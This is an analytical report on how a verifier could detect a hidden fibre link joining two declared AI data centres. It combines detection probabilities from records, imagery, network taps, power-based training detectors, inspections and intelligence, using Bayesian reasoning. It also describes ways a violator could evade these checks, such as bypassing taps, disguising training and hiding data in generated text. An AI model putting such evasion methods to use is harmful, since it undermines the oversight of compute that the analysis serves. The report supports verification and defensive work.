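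In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) describes a larger search by the data company WireScreen, which covered more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Many notices on official procurement channels openly named NVIDIA products. Others disguised American chips inside server systems labelled as domestic.

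These investigations show that the controls missed some chips, but not what share they missed. Calculating that share would require the total number of restricted chips that reached China, and the investigators could count only the cases that left a record. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the total. The undercount could be large because smuggled chips may lack the formal records that financial and supply-chain checks depend on (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*).

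AI chips should be easier to track than optical equipment. The chips that the universities bought cost about $30,000 each. Koopmanschap and Barten base their case for chip tracking on the small number of suppliers, since TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Nobody has made a similar case for transceivers. Export controls fail when a forbidden buyer gets the goods, but the operator of a declared AI site is a legitimate buyer of optical equipment and may not need to smuggle anything. To catch a violation by that operator, a tracking system would have to follow each part to the port where it is plugged in.

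### Where the fibre enters the building

Inspectors, unlike satellites, can walk around the building and look at every cable that enters it. They can compare the cables with the register, follow strands to their ports and read the capacity off the equipment. They can do this throughout operation, and during installation if a visit happens to fall then. Inspection applies to all three routes, but it works least well for carrier capacity, where the inspector may find only a declared cable to a declared carrier.

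An inspector can see the end of a cable but not where it leads. A single cable can contain many strands, so the pair of fibres used for a hidden link may run inside a cable that inspectors have already accepted. Spare strands, alarm lines and carriers' own equipment are common in data centres, so inspectors could mistake them for part of a hidden link, or a violator could pass off a hidden link as one of them. Routine inspections come with notice, so the violator has time to unplug the equipment and say that the fibre is dark (unused).

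Inspecting a building during construction would be more thorough. Baker and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies the design of nuclear facilities, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure there are no hidden rooms or piping. They suggest similar checks for rooms that could hold undeclared chips, and inspectors could look for undeclared conduit on the same visits. Many AI sites are already built, so inspectors can no longer check them during construction.

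A challenge inspection gives a violator less time to hide evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand one at any facility in any member state, which has no right to refuse. But no member has ever done so (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*), so the convention provides no record of how well such inspections work. There is also no measured error rate for inspectors looking for undeclared fibre. A company could measure it fairly simply by hiding a connection in a real data centre and sending in inspectors who do not know where it is.

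### Taps on the declared connections

A network tap copies the traffic on a connection without disrupting it. Cankaya proposes taps on the few fibre connections that leave the building. The taps would record each message's time, addressing information and hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. The operator would keep the contents. The verifier could later pick any fingerprint and demand the data behind it, and a secure facility would then check the data against the operator's declaration without revealing it to the verifier.

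This would make it much riskier to send updates as encrypted traffic over declared internet connections. Total volume would be even less useful for detecting them than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures suggest. Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs serving a language model produce about 0.77 Gbit/s, mostly because each token travels in about 250 bytes of packaging. A site with 100,000 GPUs would then send about 300 Gbit/s, nearly 20 times what Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures imply. Updates at 0.1 Gbit/s would make up one part in 3,000 of that traffic. A verifier choosing fingerprints at random would have to check thousands to have a good chance of finding an update, but it could use the addresses to focus on traffic bound for the operator's other sites.

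Cankaya estimates that materials for the taps would cost $885,000 at a site with 200,000 GPUs, allowing for 100 times the estimated traffic. That is about 0.01% of what Colossus cost.

Like the counting software that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, a tap does not record traffic on a cable that bypasses it, so its log would look just like that of a compliant site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed tap design and states that all of it depends on the tapped connections being the only way out. The paper leaves the physical monitoring that would guarantee this to others.

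Even a perfectly placed tap can miss hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs, all serving customers at full speed, could conceal about 40 Mbit/s in small variations in the text it generates. A violator would gain little from this, because it is less than half of the 100 Mbit/s in the most compressed arrangement, and chips busy serving customers cannot train.

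Taps on the networks inside the building would help detect a bypass, because the updates have to travel from the chips to the hidden port. These taps are harder to build and more expensive. Tapping the optical part of the network between chips would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's price. Cankaya expects internal taps to sample the traffic rather than capture all of it. Chips in the same rack often communicate over copper, which a simple optical splitter cannot tap, and a group of more than 9,000 Google chips can complete a training run without sending data past a tap placed between groups. Nobody has measured how often taps of either kind would miss a hidden link.

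### What were the chips doing?

A violator who routes a cable around a tap must still run the chips to train a model. Verifiers could therefore ask the operator to account for all the work its chips did and look for discrepancies. Baker and colleagues list three signs of undeclared work: declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, chips that draw more power than those jobs need, and a detailed pattern of power use that does not match those jobs. This evidence appears only while the chips are running, but it does not depend on how the violator hides the link.

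If the operator declares that both sites are serving finished models to customers, any sign of training contradicts the declaration. Training detectors are the best-measured tools in the field. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes one that uses a power meter outside the operator's control. Chips in training draw more power while they compute than while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. The detector tracks the cycle even as its timing drifts. On simulated five-minute power readings, it caught at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms on 1% of the readings from sites that were serving models.

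A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day. Combining the periods reduces both false alarms and missed detections. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising training, and the most effective hid it in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. This disguise varied the amount of work in each step so much that, in small-scale tests, the model needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same quality. A violator who had linked two sites to double its computing power would lose almost all of the gain at the low end of that range, and at the high end would make slower progress than one site training without the disguise.

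These results come from simulated data, and other loads with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector. The detector searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, but each step in the one-trillion-parameter example lasts 10 seconds, or 0.1 cycles per second. The verifier would have to extend the search to slower rhythms and measure the error rates again.

Measurements on real hardware come from much closer to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite two examples. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy using a probe on a GPU's power cables. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98.2% using the chips' own counters, but their accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them.

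An operator could instead declare a separate, permitted training run at each site. This is the better cover story, because a detector that recognises training would find only what the operator has already admitted. The verifier would have to show that the two runs are really one. If the sites exchange updates at every step, they have to keep the same timing, and power meters at both sites might show it. Low-communication training weakens this clue, since each site can work at its own pace between exchanges. There seems to be no published test that compares power readings from two sites.

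Repeating part of the declared work looks more promising. Baker and colleagues describe a check in which the verifier takes a saved copy of the model, reruns a randomly chosen segment of the training on trusted chips, and compares the result with the next saved copy. This should reveal a link only if the segment includes an exchange of updates between the sites, because the model then changes in response to data that only the other site processed. Between exchanges, a linked site trains exactly as an unlinked one would. The segments therefore need to be long enough to include an exchange, which takes a lot of computing if the sites exchange updates only every 100 steps.

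The operator could invent data or code to explain the change. Baker and colleagues list tests for this kind of forgery among the unsolved problems. They also expect that any account based on outside measurements could leave a small share of the computing unexplained. That should matter less here than in a search for a small secret project, because a violator who links two sites wants to use most of the chips at both.

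A failed check may have an innocent cause. Chips break down, operators keep poor logs, and the same computation can give slightly different results each time it runs. Unexplained activity is a strong reason to look for a link, but it does not show where the cable is.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People can reveal a link at any stage and over any route, even one that is only planned. Baker and colleagues count 287 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. Far fewer need to know about a hidden link. The engineers who run the training job would probably realise that it spans two sites, but a technician who connects the fibre may not know what it is for. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence "unclear", because it depends on how many accomplices there are and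 how loyal they are. They also expect the number of accomplices to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Governments can encourage whistleblowers. Scher points to the American financial regulator's programme, which gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviews, since it lets inspectors question a facility's staff. Polygraph tests are a weaker tool. The CIA and the NSA require them for their own personnel, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, so a failed test would at best justify further investigation.

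It can be hard to tell which parts of a tip are true. An employee who reports an unlisted cable may be right about the cable but wrong about its purpose, and a resentful former employee may invent the whole story. No one has measured how often either error occurs, or how often a conspiracy of this size stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence as highly feasible and ready within a year, but that rating is a judgement of how soon states could use it, not how often it would succeed.

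National intelligence agencies can also intercept communications and break into computers, neither of which requires the violator's cooperation. Their findings are harder to use, because other countries may be unable to check them and an agency may withhold them to protect a source. This kind of intelligence is therefore better for producing a cue than for confirming one.

### Which of Rahman's ratings carry over?

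Rahman rates six countermeasures against a developer who spreads undeclared chips over many small sites. The ratings are Rahman's judgements, not measurements, and Rahman assumes that each countermeasure is in place. The last column of the table, which is not from Rahman, applies the reasoning behind the ratings to two declared sites with a hidden link.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state actors | Against states | When all chips are declared |
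|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Still weak |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Practical, but only on declared connections |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Confirms the chip count but does not reveal the link |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | No use |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Still useful, but with fewer potential informants |
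| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Still useful, with no need to search for the sites |

Traffic monitoring works poorly because the data is encrypted and easily disguised. Barnett is slightly more hopeful that providers could spot suspicious transfers, but agrees that a competent adversary might defeat them. Declaring the chips doesn't make this monitoring more effective, but it lets the verifier put taps at the two buildings. Taps are a stronger measure, except against a cable that bypasses them.

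Rahman rejects bandwidth caps, despite their high rating against companies, because governments would have to slow down ordinary households' connections to make them work. That objection doesn't apply to a cap on two known buildings. But a cap on declared connections wouldn't limit traffic on a hidden cable, and might encourage the violator to lay one.

The high rating for whistleblowers against companies depends on scale. A developer with hundreds of sites has to hire many people to equip and maintain them, and any of those people could talk. Two sites that already have their staff give far fewer outsiders a reason to be suspicious, so "high" is probably too generous for a hidden link between them. The low rating against states seems right for a hidden link too, since one country's programme cannot easily reach or protect insiders in another.

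Challenge inspections gain the most because both buildings are already known and teams can go to them at once. In the scattered case, somebody has to find a site first, and the inspection is valuable for what inspectors learn there about the other sites. Whether the rating should rise from "medium" to "high" depends on how well inspectors can find a deliberately hidden fibre pair, which nobody has measured.

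Rahman also mentions a chip-tracking measure that would restrict the link itself, which is to build chips that exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. This would prevent two declared sites from exchanging full updates at every step, whatever cable joined them, though a limit on high speeds might still permit low-communication training. Current chips lack this feature, and manufacturers could not add it to most of those already in use.

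## How are the signals combined into one probability?

The verifier needs only one source of evidence to work, so several weak sources can make a fairly strong system, provided that they do not all miss the same links. To calculate a single probability, the verifier needs the chance that each source produces a cue, a rule for combining those chances, and some idea of how often the sources fail together.

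### Multiplying the misses

Two sources are independent if the failure of one has no bearing on whether the other fails. The chance that both miss is then the product of their separate chances of missing. If each of two sources has a 30% chance of producing a cue, both miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so the chance of at least one cue is 51%. Adding the two rates would give 60%, which is too high because it counts twice the links that both sources find. For any number of independent sources, with chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ:

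P(at least one cue | link) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Listner, Canty and colleagues apply this rule to nuclear inspection in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. They estimate the chance that each inspection measure misses each step of an acquisition path, then multiply those chances together. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on checking AI chips, uses the same logic to argue that a defender can keep adding layers until cheating is no longer worth the risk, because a cheater who must stay hidden has to succeed every time.

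The table applies the rule to the two sites 100 km apart. All its percentages are illustrative. Each source's rate is its chance of producing a cue within two years of the start of work on the link.

| Source (illustrative rates) | New cable | Existing conduit or dark fibre | Carrier capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Imagery | 40% | 2% | 0% |
| Equipment tracking | 20% | 15% | 5% |
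| Routine inspection | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Intelligence | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| **At least one cue, if independent** | **84%** | **61%** | **39%** |

For existing fibre, the chance that all five sources miss the link is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.75, or 39%, so the chance of getting at least one cue is 61%. The best single source has a 30% chance of producing a cue on this route.

The formula also shows how much each source contributes. With these illustrative rates, a verifier without satellite images would see its chance of detecting a new cable fall from 84% to 73%, and its chance of detecting a link over existing fibre fall from 61% to 60%. Without routine inspections, the chance for existing fibre would fall from 61% to 44%. A budget designed for finding trenches would therefore be poorly suited to finding dark fibre.

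A new source helps most where the others are weak. The table leaves out monitoring of the chips' work, because nobody seems to have tested whether it can reveal that two declared training runs are really one. If it had a 20% chance of producing a cue on every route (again an illustrative figure), the total would rise by 3 percentage points for a new cable, 8 for existing fibre and 12 for carrier capacity.

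All these totals depend on an agreement that has already settled what the verifier may do. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) describes a workshop on an imaginary treaty that let each of two states deploy 500 warheads. In its example of cheating, a state loads declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft, raising its deployed total to 660. The warheads and aircraft are legal while they stay in reserve, much as two declared AI sites are legal until someone links them. The participants could map the steps of such a scheme, but they could not calculate its overall chance of detection because the imaginary states had not agreed on any verification measures. They could still use the map to see where a measure would help most.

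### From a cue to confirmed detection

Suppose, for illustration, that a cue leads to a challenge inspection 80% of the time, and that inspectors find the link in 70% of those inspections. An inspection may not follow because the verifier judges the cue too weak or the host state stalls, and inspectors can miss a well-disguised fibre pair. A cue then leads to a confirmed detection 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time. After multiplying by the chance of a cue, the overall chance of a confirmed detection is 47% for a new cable, 34% for existing fibre and 22% for carrier capacity.

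Extra sources of cues can't make up for weak follow-up. A verifier that received a cue about every hidden link would still confirm only 56% of them. On existing fibre, adding the sixth source, with its 20% rate, would raise confirmed detection from 34% to 38%. Holding a challenge inspection after every cue, instead of after four in five, would raise it from 34% to 42% without any new sensors.

Evidence can also be lost before anyone considers an inspection. Listner and colleagues divide information handling into five stages (planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination) and combine their errors assuming that the stages fail independently. If each stage loses 10% of the cases that reach it, 0.9⁵ = 59% get through all five and 41% are lost. The 10% is illustrative, but large organisations do lose information, and a satellite image that nobody opens counts as a miss even if it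 clearly shows the trench.

Cues vary a good deal, which the single figure of 56% does not show. An inspector who has found an unlisted port on a routine visit is already close to proof. A technical anomaly is much harder to follow up, because it may have an innocent cause. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a violator who expects the verifier to attribute anomalies to malfunction has less reason to fear producing one. An 80% chance of a challenge inspection therefore looks optimistic for technical anomalies.

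If the claim is about confirmed detection within two years, the 56% should, strictly speaking, apply only to cues that leave time for an inspection. A cue in the last month probably comes too late to be confirmed in time.

### Careless and careful violators

The totals so far assume that the signals are independent, which is doubtful because some violators are better at hiding things than others. A violator who is careful about permits will probably be careful about transceivers too.

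Take five sources that each catch 30% of hidden links. If they are independent, the chance of at least one cue is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Now suppose that half of all violators are careless and have a 55% chance of tripping each source, while the other half are careful and have a 5% chance. (These rates are illustrative too.) Each source still catches 30% of links on average, so a test of any one source would give the same result as before. But the five together now do much worse:

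| Violator (illustrative rates) | Chance of a cue from each source | Chance of at least one cue from five |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 55% | 98% |
| Careful | 5% | 23% |
| Half of each | 30% on average | 60% |

The combined probability falls from 83% to 60% because the sources often detect the same violators. A careless violator typically triggers two or three of the five sources, and detections after the first don't raise the chance of having at least one. Most careful violators trigger none.

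When the sources are considered one at a time, the first has a 30% chance of producing a cue. If it misses, the violator is more likely to be a careful one, and the second source's chance drops to 21%. After four misses, the violator is almost certainly careful, and the fifth source has only a 7% chance. An analyst who multiplied by 0.7 at every step would assume a 30% chance for the fifth source too, which is more than four times too high.

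Adding more sources of the same kind raises the chance of detection less than the independence formula implies. Ten independent sources, each with a 30% chance of detecting the link, would together have a 97% chance. Against the mixed group of violators, ten sources have only a 70% chance, and against the careful ones 40%.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a combination of methods could work like slices of Swiss cheese, with the strengths of some methods covering the holes in others. They do not quantify the effect. The analogy fits a violator who evades some methods well and others poorly, but a careful violator weakens all the methods at once and tries to make the same link escape every one.

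### Why sources fail together

Carefulness is a rather vague cause, and a verifier needs to know the specific causes of dependence to address it. At least four things could weaken several sources together.

One is a cover story. Suppose the operator sets up a small company that supposedly sells backup connections to local businesses. The company applies for the permit, leases the fibre and orders the optical equipment. The permit, the lease, the customs form and the label on the port then all agree, which will reassure an analyst who compares them. Such covers are common in nuclear smuggling. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes sophisticated smugglers who use front companies, forged documents and laundered money to work inside the legal systems of trade, finance and transport, and who too often escape detection.

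A compromised register can also defeat two checks at once. Equipment trackers compare shipments with the register of declared equipment, and inspectors compare ports with it. If somebody has altered the entry so that the hidden fibre appears as an alarm line, both checks will pass.

The effect of a compromised register on the total depends on whether the estimated detection rates already allow for it. Suppose the register is compromised half the time, and that equipment tracking and routine inspection are useless when it is. If the illustrative rates for existing fibre (15% and 30%) already allow for this, the total falls only from 61% to 58%, because just two of the five sources are linked. But if the people who estimated those rates assumed the register was never compromised, the true rates are half as large and the total is 47%. Overstating the rates would therefore change the total far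 more than ignoring the dependence between the two sources. A verifier can guard against both errors by keeping a copy of the register that the host state cannot edit.

A capable security service can compromise a whole class of sources at once. In the Second World War, British intelligence turned German agents in Britain into double agents. *OSS Double Agent Operations*, an article published by the CIA, quotes the British conclusion that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country." Germany's several agents there were in effect a single source controlled by its enemy. If the violator is a state, the service that watches the engineers may also handle the whistleblower hotline and choose the interpreters for the inspectors' interviews. Intelligence from five people inside such a country should therefore not count as five independent signals.

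The remaining reason detection methods can fail together is the size of the violation. Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection, but their analysis of hidden data centres shows that several methods weaken together as the facility shrinks. A facility with the computing power of 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container. It has no distinctive cooling equipment visible by satellite, draws about as much electricity as a mid-size commercial customer, and employs few people who could reveal it. Similarly, a link of only 0.1 Gbit/s may not show up in records, imagery or equipment tracking.

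Dependence between sources can occasionally help the verifier. A violator who lays a private cable to stay out of a carrier's records has to dig, which satellites can detect. One who avoids the tracked supply of transceivers has to use middlemen, any of whom might talk. When avoiding one source increases exposure to another, the sources tend to catch different links, and the combined probability of detection is higher than the independence formula gives. This is probably the best argument for watching all three concealment routes at once, though a violator with plenty of time and money can look for a route that avoids the trade-off.

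### Limits that hold under any dependence

Even a verifier that knows nothing about the dependence can put limits on the total. These follow from the individual rates alone:

largest single rate ≤ P(at least one cue | link) ≤ sum of the rates (or 100%, if the sum is larger)

The lower limit applies when the best source catches every link that the others catch, and the upper limit applies when no two sources catch the same link. For existing fibre, the largest rate is 30%, for routine inspection, and the five rates add up to 82%. The chance of at least one cue is therefore between 30% and 82%, and the 61% from the independence formula is only one possible value in that range.

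| Route (all figures illustrative) | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cable | 40% | 84% | 100% |
| Existing conduit or dark fibre | 30% | 61% | 82% |
| Carrier capacity | 20% | 39% | 45% |

The ranges for a new cable (as low as 40%) and carrier capacity (as high as 45%) overlap, so a verifier who knew nothing about how the sources depend on each other could not be sure that the cable is easier to detect. In practice, a verifier would know something about this dependence. If the main shared cause is how careful the violator is, and more care never makes any source more likely to catch the link, then the sources fail together more often than they would if they were independent. The probability calculated by assuming independence is then the upper limit, and the range for existing fibre narrows to between 30% and 61%.

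These limits are only as accurate as the rates used to calculate them. If the true rate for routine inspection is 10% rather than 30%, the lower limit for existing fibre falls to 25%, the estimated rate for intelligence. If that estimate is also too high, the limit falls further.

Converting the limits into a range for confirmed detection also requires assuming that follow-up works equally well after any cue. With a follow-up success rate of 56%, the range for existing fibre becomes 17% to 46%. A range this wide is hard to present to a minister, but giving 34% alone would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Forecasters of secret AI projects face the same difficulty. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much of the world's AI computing power China could divert before an agreement without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader commenting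 on the group's post *additional research for plan a* quotes the estimate as 0.1% to 1.4%, a fourteenfold range that is meant to have only an 80% chance of containing the answer. In the post, the group calls its modelling a best guess and says that team members had different intuitions. The estimate concerns diverted chips, so it does not apply directly to links between declared sites.

### Drawing the shared causes

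A Bayesian network lets analysts write down their beliefs about dependence and calculate its effect. It is a diagram in which each circle, or node, stands for something uncertain, and arrows run from causes to effects without forming a loop. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' states. Once the tables are complete, software can calculate the probability of any node and update it when analysts observe the state of another node.

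*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (Beaumont and Huth, 2017) introduces the idea with a textbook example of two neighbours, Holmes and Watson. Rain wets both their lawns, and Holmes also has a sprinkler. With a 30% chance of rain, Holmes's lawn has a 35% chance of being wet. If Watson's lawn is wet, that figure rises to 66%, because Watson's wet lawn is evidence of rain, even though it has no effect on Holmes's lawn. In the same way, two sources that never communicate can still fail together because they face the same careful violator.

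The main example is an arms-control inspection, modelled on a joint exercise by Britain and Norway. A host country presents a sealed box and declares that it contains a nuclear weapon. The inspectors may not look inside, so they use a detector that shows a green light if the radiation matches weapons plutonium and a red light if it doesn't. The host supplies a pool of these detectors. The inspectors pick one or two to use and take away some of the others to check for tampering.

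The host can cheat by tampering with detectors, by putting a substitute source of plutonium in the box, or by doing both. In the network, the choice of cheating method is a shared cause of what happens elsewhere in the inspection. Beaumont and Huth did not know how likely each method was, so they replaced those probabilities with variables and had software search for the highest and lowest results that any values could produce. The chance that the inspectors would find a tampered detector ranged from practically zero to 19.7%, depending only on the method. (This figure also counts the possibility that the host is not cheating at all, so it is lower than a detection probability would be.)

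The low end is the case where the host relies entirely on substitute plutonium. All the detectors are then genuine, so examining them reveals nothing, however skilled the inspectors are. Beaumont and Huth conclude that the inspectors should also have a monitor at the entrance to stop anyone carrying radioactive material in or out. Similarly, a verifier that relies on network taps needs a different measure to catch a cable that bypasses them, because a better tap would not detect it either.

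The paper describes some of the probabilities in that model as somewhat arbitrary, although those for the detector come from experiments. The 19.7% is therefore not worth applying to other problems. The method of searching for the highest and lowest results is more useful, because a verifier of AI agreements would have just as little data.

### A network for existing fibre

A simple Bayesian network for a hidden link over existing fibre needs one shared cause, how careful the violator is, with arrows to all five sources and to the challenge inspection result. The illustrative rates below have the same averages as those in the earlier table, with half of violators assumed to be careful.

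| Existing conduit or dark fibre (illustrative) | Careless violator | Careful violator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Imagery | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Equipment tracking | 27% | 3% | 15% |
| Routine inspection | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Intelligence | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| **At least one cue** | **84%** | **19%** | **52%** |
| Challenge inspection finds the link, if it takes place | 85% | 55% | 70% |
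| **Confirmed detection** | **57%** | **8%** | **33%** |

The chance of a cue falls from 61% to 52%, but the average chance of confirmed detection falls only from 34% in the simple chain to 33%. The simple chain overstates the chance of a cue and understates how often a challenge inspection succeeds, and these errors happen to almost cancel out. About 81% of cues come from careless violators, whose links are easier to find, so inspectors who follow up a cue succeed 79% of the time rather than 70%.

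That average is of little use to anyone planning a violation, since the planner knows roughly how careful the operation will be. It is also of little use to a verifier whose main worry is a well-organised state, for which the network gives an 8% chance of detection. Nobody could have worked out that figure from the five average rates at the top of the table, however accurate they were.

The assumption that half of violators are careful is a guess, which analysts could replace with a range, following Beaumont and Huth's approach. If they can say only that between half and four fifths of violators are careful, the chance of at least one cue is between 32% and 52%. They could also add other shared causes, such as the compromised registry, with arrows to equipment tracking and inspection, or a security service, with arrows to each human source. But each addition requires more probabilities, and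 the tables grow quickly. Some tables in the arms-control network have thousands of entries.

Experts have to supply most of these numbers. Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built Bayesian networks that combine text, images and sensor readings to assess countries' nuclear activities. According to *The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models Developed for Multi-Source Signature Assessment*, they tested one by checking whether it helped non-experts reach conclusions similar to those of specialists. This is a sensible test of whether a model captures expert opinion, but it cannot show whether the experts are right. *A Bayesian Model to Assess the Size of North Korea's Uranium Enrichment* uses a network more narrowly, to estimate the country's stocks of centrifuge parts. It accounts for how uncertainty about one quantity affects another and feeds the results into a simulation,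 which produces a spread of possible enrichment capacities instead of a single figure. An estimate for hidden links should probably take the same form.

### When one source directs another

Sources also depend on one another because verifiers use one source to decide where to point the next. A Bayesian network represents this dependence as an arrow from one source to another. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to plan inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten see satellites as a first filter for large data centres, backed up by other methods. Baker and colleagues expect images and open-source information to be especially helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

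For a new cable, the illustrative rates are 30% for records and 40% for imagery. If a permit prompts the verifier to order sharper and more frequent images of that stretch of road, and these raise the chance of seeing the trench to 70%, the chance that both sources point to the link rises from 12% to 21%. The chance of at least one cue stays at 84%, because the verifier orders the extra images only after the permit has already provided one. The benefit is a higher chance of confirmation later, since a permit and a photograph of a trench together make a better case for a challenge inspection than either alone. However, the two cues are not fully separate evidence, because an analyst who has been told where to look is also more likely to mistake a new water main for a cable.

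A hint too weak to count as a cue can still raise the chance of getting one. A routine permit for roadworks between the two sites would not make anybody suspicious, but it might lead the verifier to buy an image it would not otherwise have bought.

Searching only where an earlier signal points is risky. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the organisation finds sites for its public list of AI data centres through news, satellite images and its own earlier research, and only then studies detailed images, permits and company documents. This is an efficient way to learn about sites that have already come to somebody's attention, but a later permit search won't add a site that the first stage missed. A verifier that bought images of a cable route only after a cue from records would save a lot of money. But at the same illustrative rates, its chance of at least one cue for a new cable would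 drop from 84% to 73%, the same as with no satellite images. Some images therefore have to cover places that no earlier cue has pointed to.

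## What does an alarm, or a clean record, show?

If two sites share a hidden link over existing fibre, the verifier in the running example has a 61% chance of getting a cue within two years, assuming its five sources fail independently. The chance that a pair of sites with a cue against it is linked also depends on the false-alarm rate and on how common hidden links are. Below, an alarm means any signal that points to a link, whether or not one exists.

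### From a prior to a conclusion

Suppose each source has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm about an innocent pair within two years. If the five sources are again assumed independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%. Suppose also that 5% of the pairs in question have a hidden link, a starting figure that statisticians call the prior. These figures are illustrative, as are the priors, costs and other rates in the examples that follow.

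Out of 10,000 pairs, 500 would have a link, and 303 of those (60.6%) would set off an alarm. Another 913 alarms would come from the 9,500 unlinked pairs. A pair with an alarm would therefore have a 25% chance of being linked (303 of 1,216). Of the 8,784 pairs without an alarm, 197 (2.2%) would have a link.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

odds of a link after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | link) ÷ P(evidence | no link)

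The last two terms form the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 60.6 ÷ 9.6, or 6.3, and silence has one of 39.4 ÷ 90.4, or 0.44. A prior of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and an alarm multiplies those odds by 6.3, to about 1 to 3.

| Prior (illustrative) | After an alarm | After two years of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 25% | 2.2% |
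| 20% | 61% | 9.8% |

Two governments could therefore study the same alarm and disagree about it without either making a mistake. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) makes this point about American disputes over Soviet compliance. O'Neill also criticises the rating system that American intelligence used in 1979, which graded verification by the chance of detecting a violation (90% or more was "high confidence") and left out false alarms.

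Very strong evidence can make the prior almost irrelevant. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) analyses a bridge partnership accused of signalling to each other. The observed play was about 4 × 10¹⁹ times more likely if they were using the alleged code than if they were not. Even so, the paper warns against the prosecutor's fallacy, treating a high likelihood ratio as a high probability of guilt. That mistake would be serious with a ratio of 6.3, because the prior would still matter.

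### Not all alarms are equal

The 25% chance of a link after an alarm is an average over alarms from five sources. A cue from routine inspection turns up for 30% of linked pairs and 2% of innocent ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 15. On its own, it raises a 5% prior to 44%. On this route, the chance of a suspicious image is 2% with or without a link, so a cue from imagery has a ratio of 1 and provides no evidence either way. Ignoring images would remove the false alarms they produce and lose almost no detections, raising the chance of a link after an alarm from 25% to 29%.

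A feature is good evidence when innocent sites rarely have it. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, so a tower on a small building is a strong hint of a hidden data centre. They also find that 43% of commercial buildings have packaged air-conditioning units, which a very small data centre might use instead. If every data centre of the relevant size had the feature, the likelihood ratio would be about 33 for the tower and about 2 for the air-conditioning unit.

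### How reassuring is silence?

Two years without an alarm lower a prior probability of 5% to 2.2%, and another two would lower it to 1.0% if the same rates applied and the periods were independent. They probably would not be independent, because a violator careful enough to escape detection for two years is likely to escape it for two more. If half of violators are careful, the detection rates used earlier for careful and careless violators give a probability of 2.7% after the first period and 2.1% after the second. The probability would fall even more slowly if the link was already in place at the start of the second period, because the verifier could no longer catch its installation.

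For a verifier that worries only about careful violators, a clean record is weak evidence of compliance. Such violators have a 19% chance of producing a cue, so a clean record lowers a 5% prior probability of a violation only to 4.5%, while an alarm raises it to about 10%. A clean record also does little to help a state prove its innocence, because honest operators and skilled violators would both usually have one.

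### Fifty sites, 1,225 pairs

Fifty declared sites form 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs. If each pair without a hidden link has a 9.6% chance of a false alarm every two years, there would be about 118 false alarms in that time, or more than one a week. If only one pair had a hidden link, each alarm would have about a 0.5% chance of pointing to it.

The same arithmetic applies to security screening. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) says that the number of errors a test makes is determined by its accuracy, the threshold for a positive result and the base rate (how common deception is). An appendix to the review estimates that if at most one person in 1,000 is a major security risk, the polygraph would wrongly flag at least hundreds of honest people for each spy it catches. Computer security has had this problem for decades. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux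 and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning systems for detecting intruders still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, so assuming 2% per source is not especially pessimistic.

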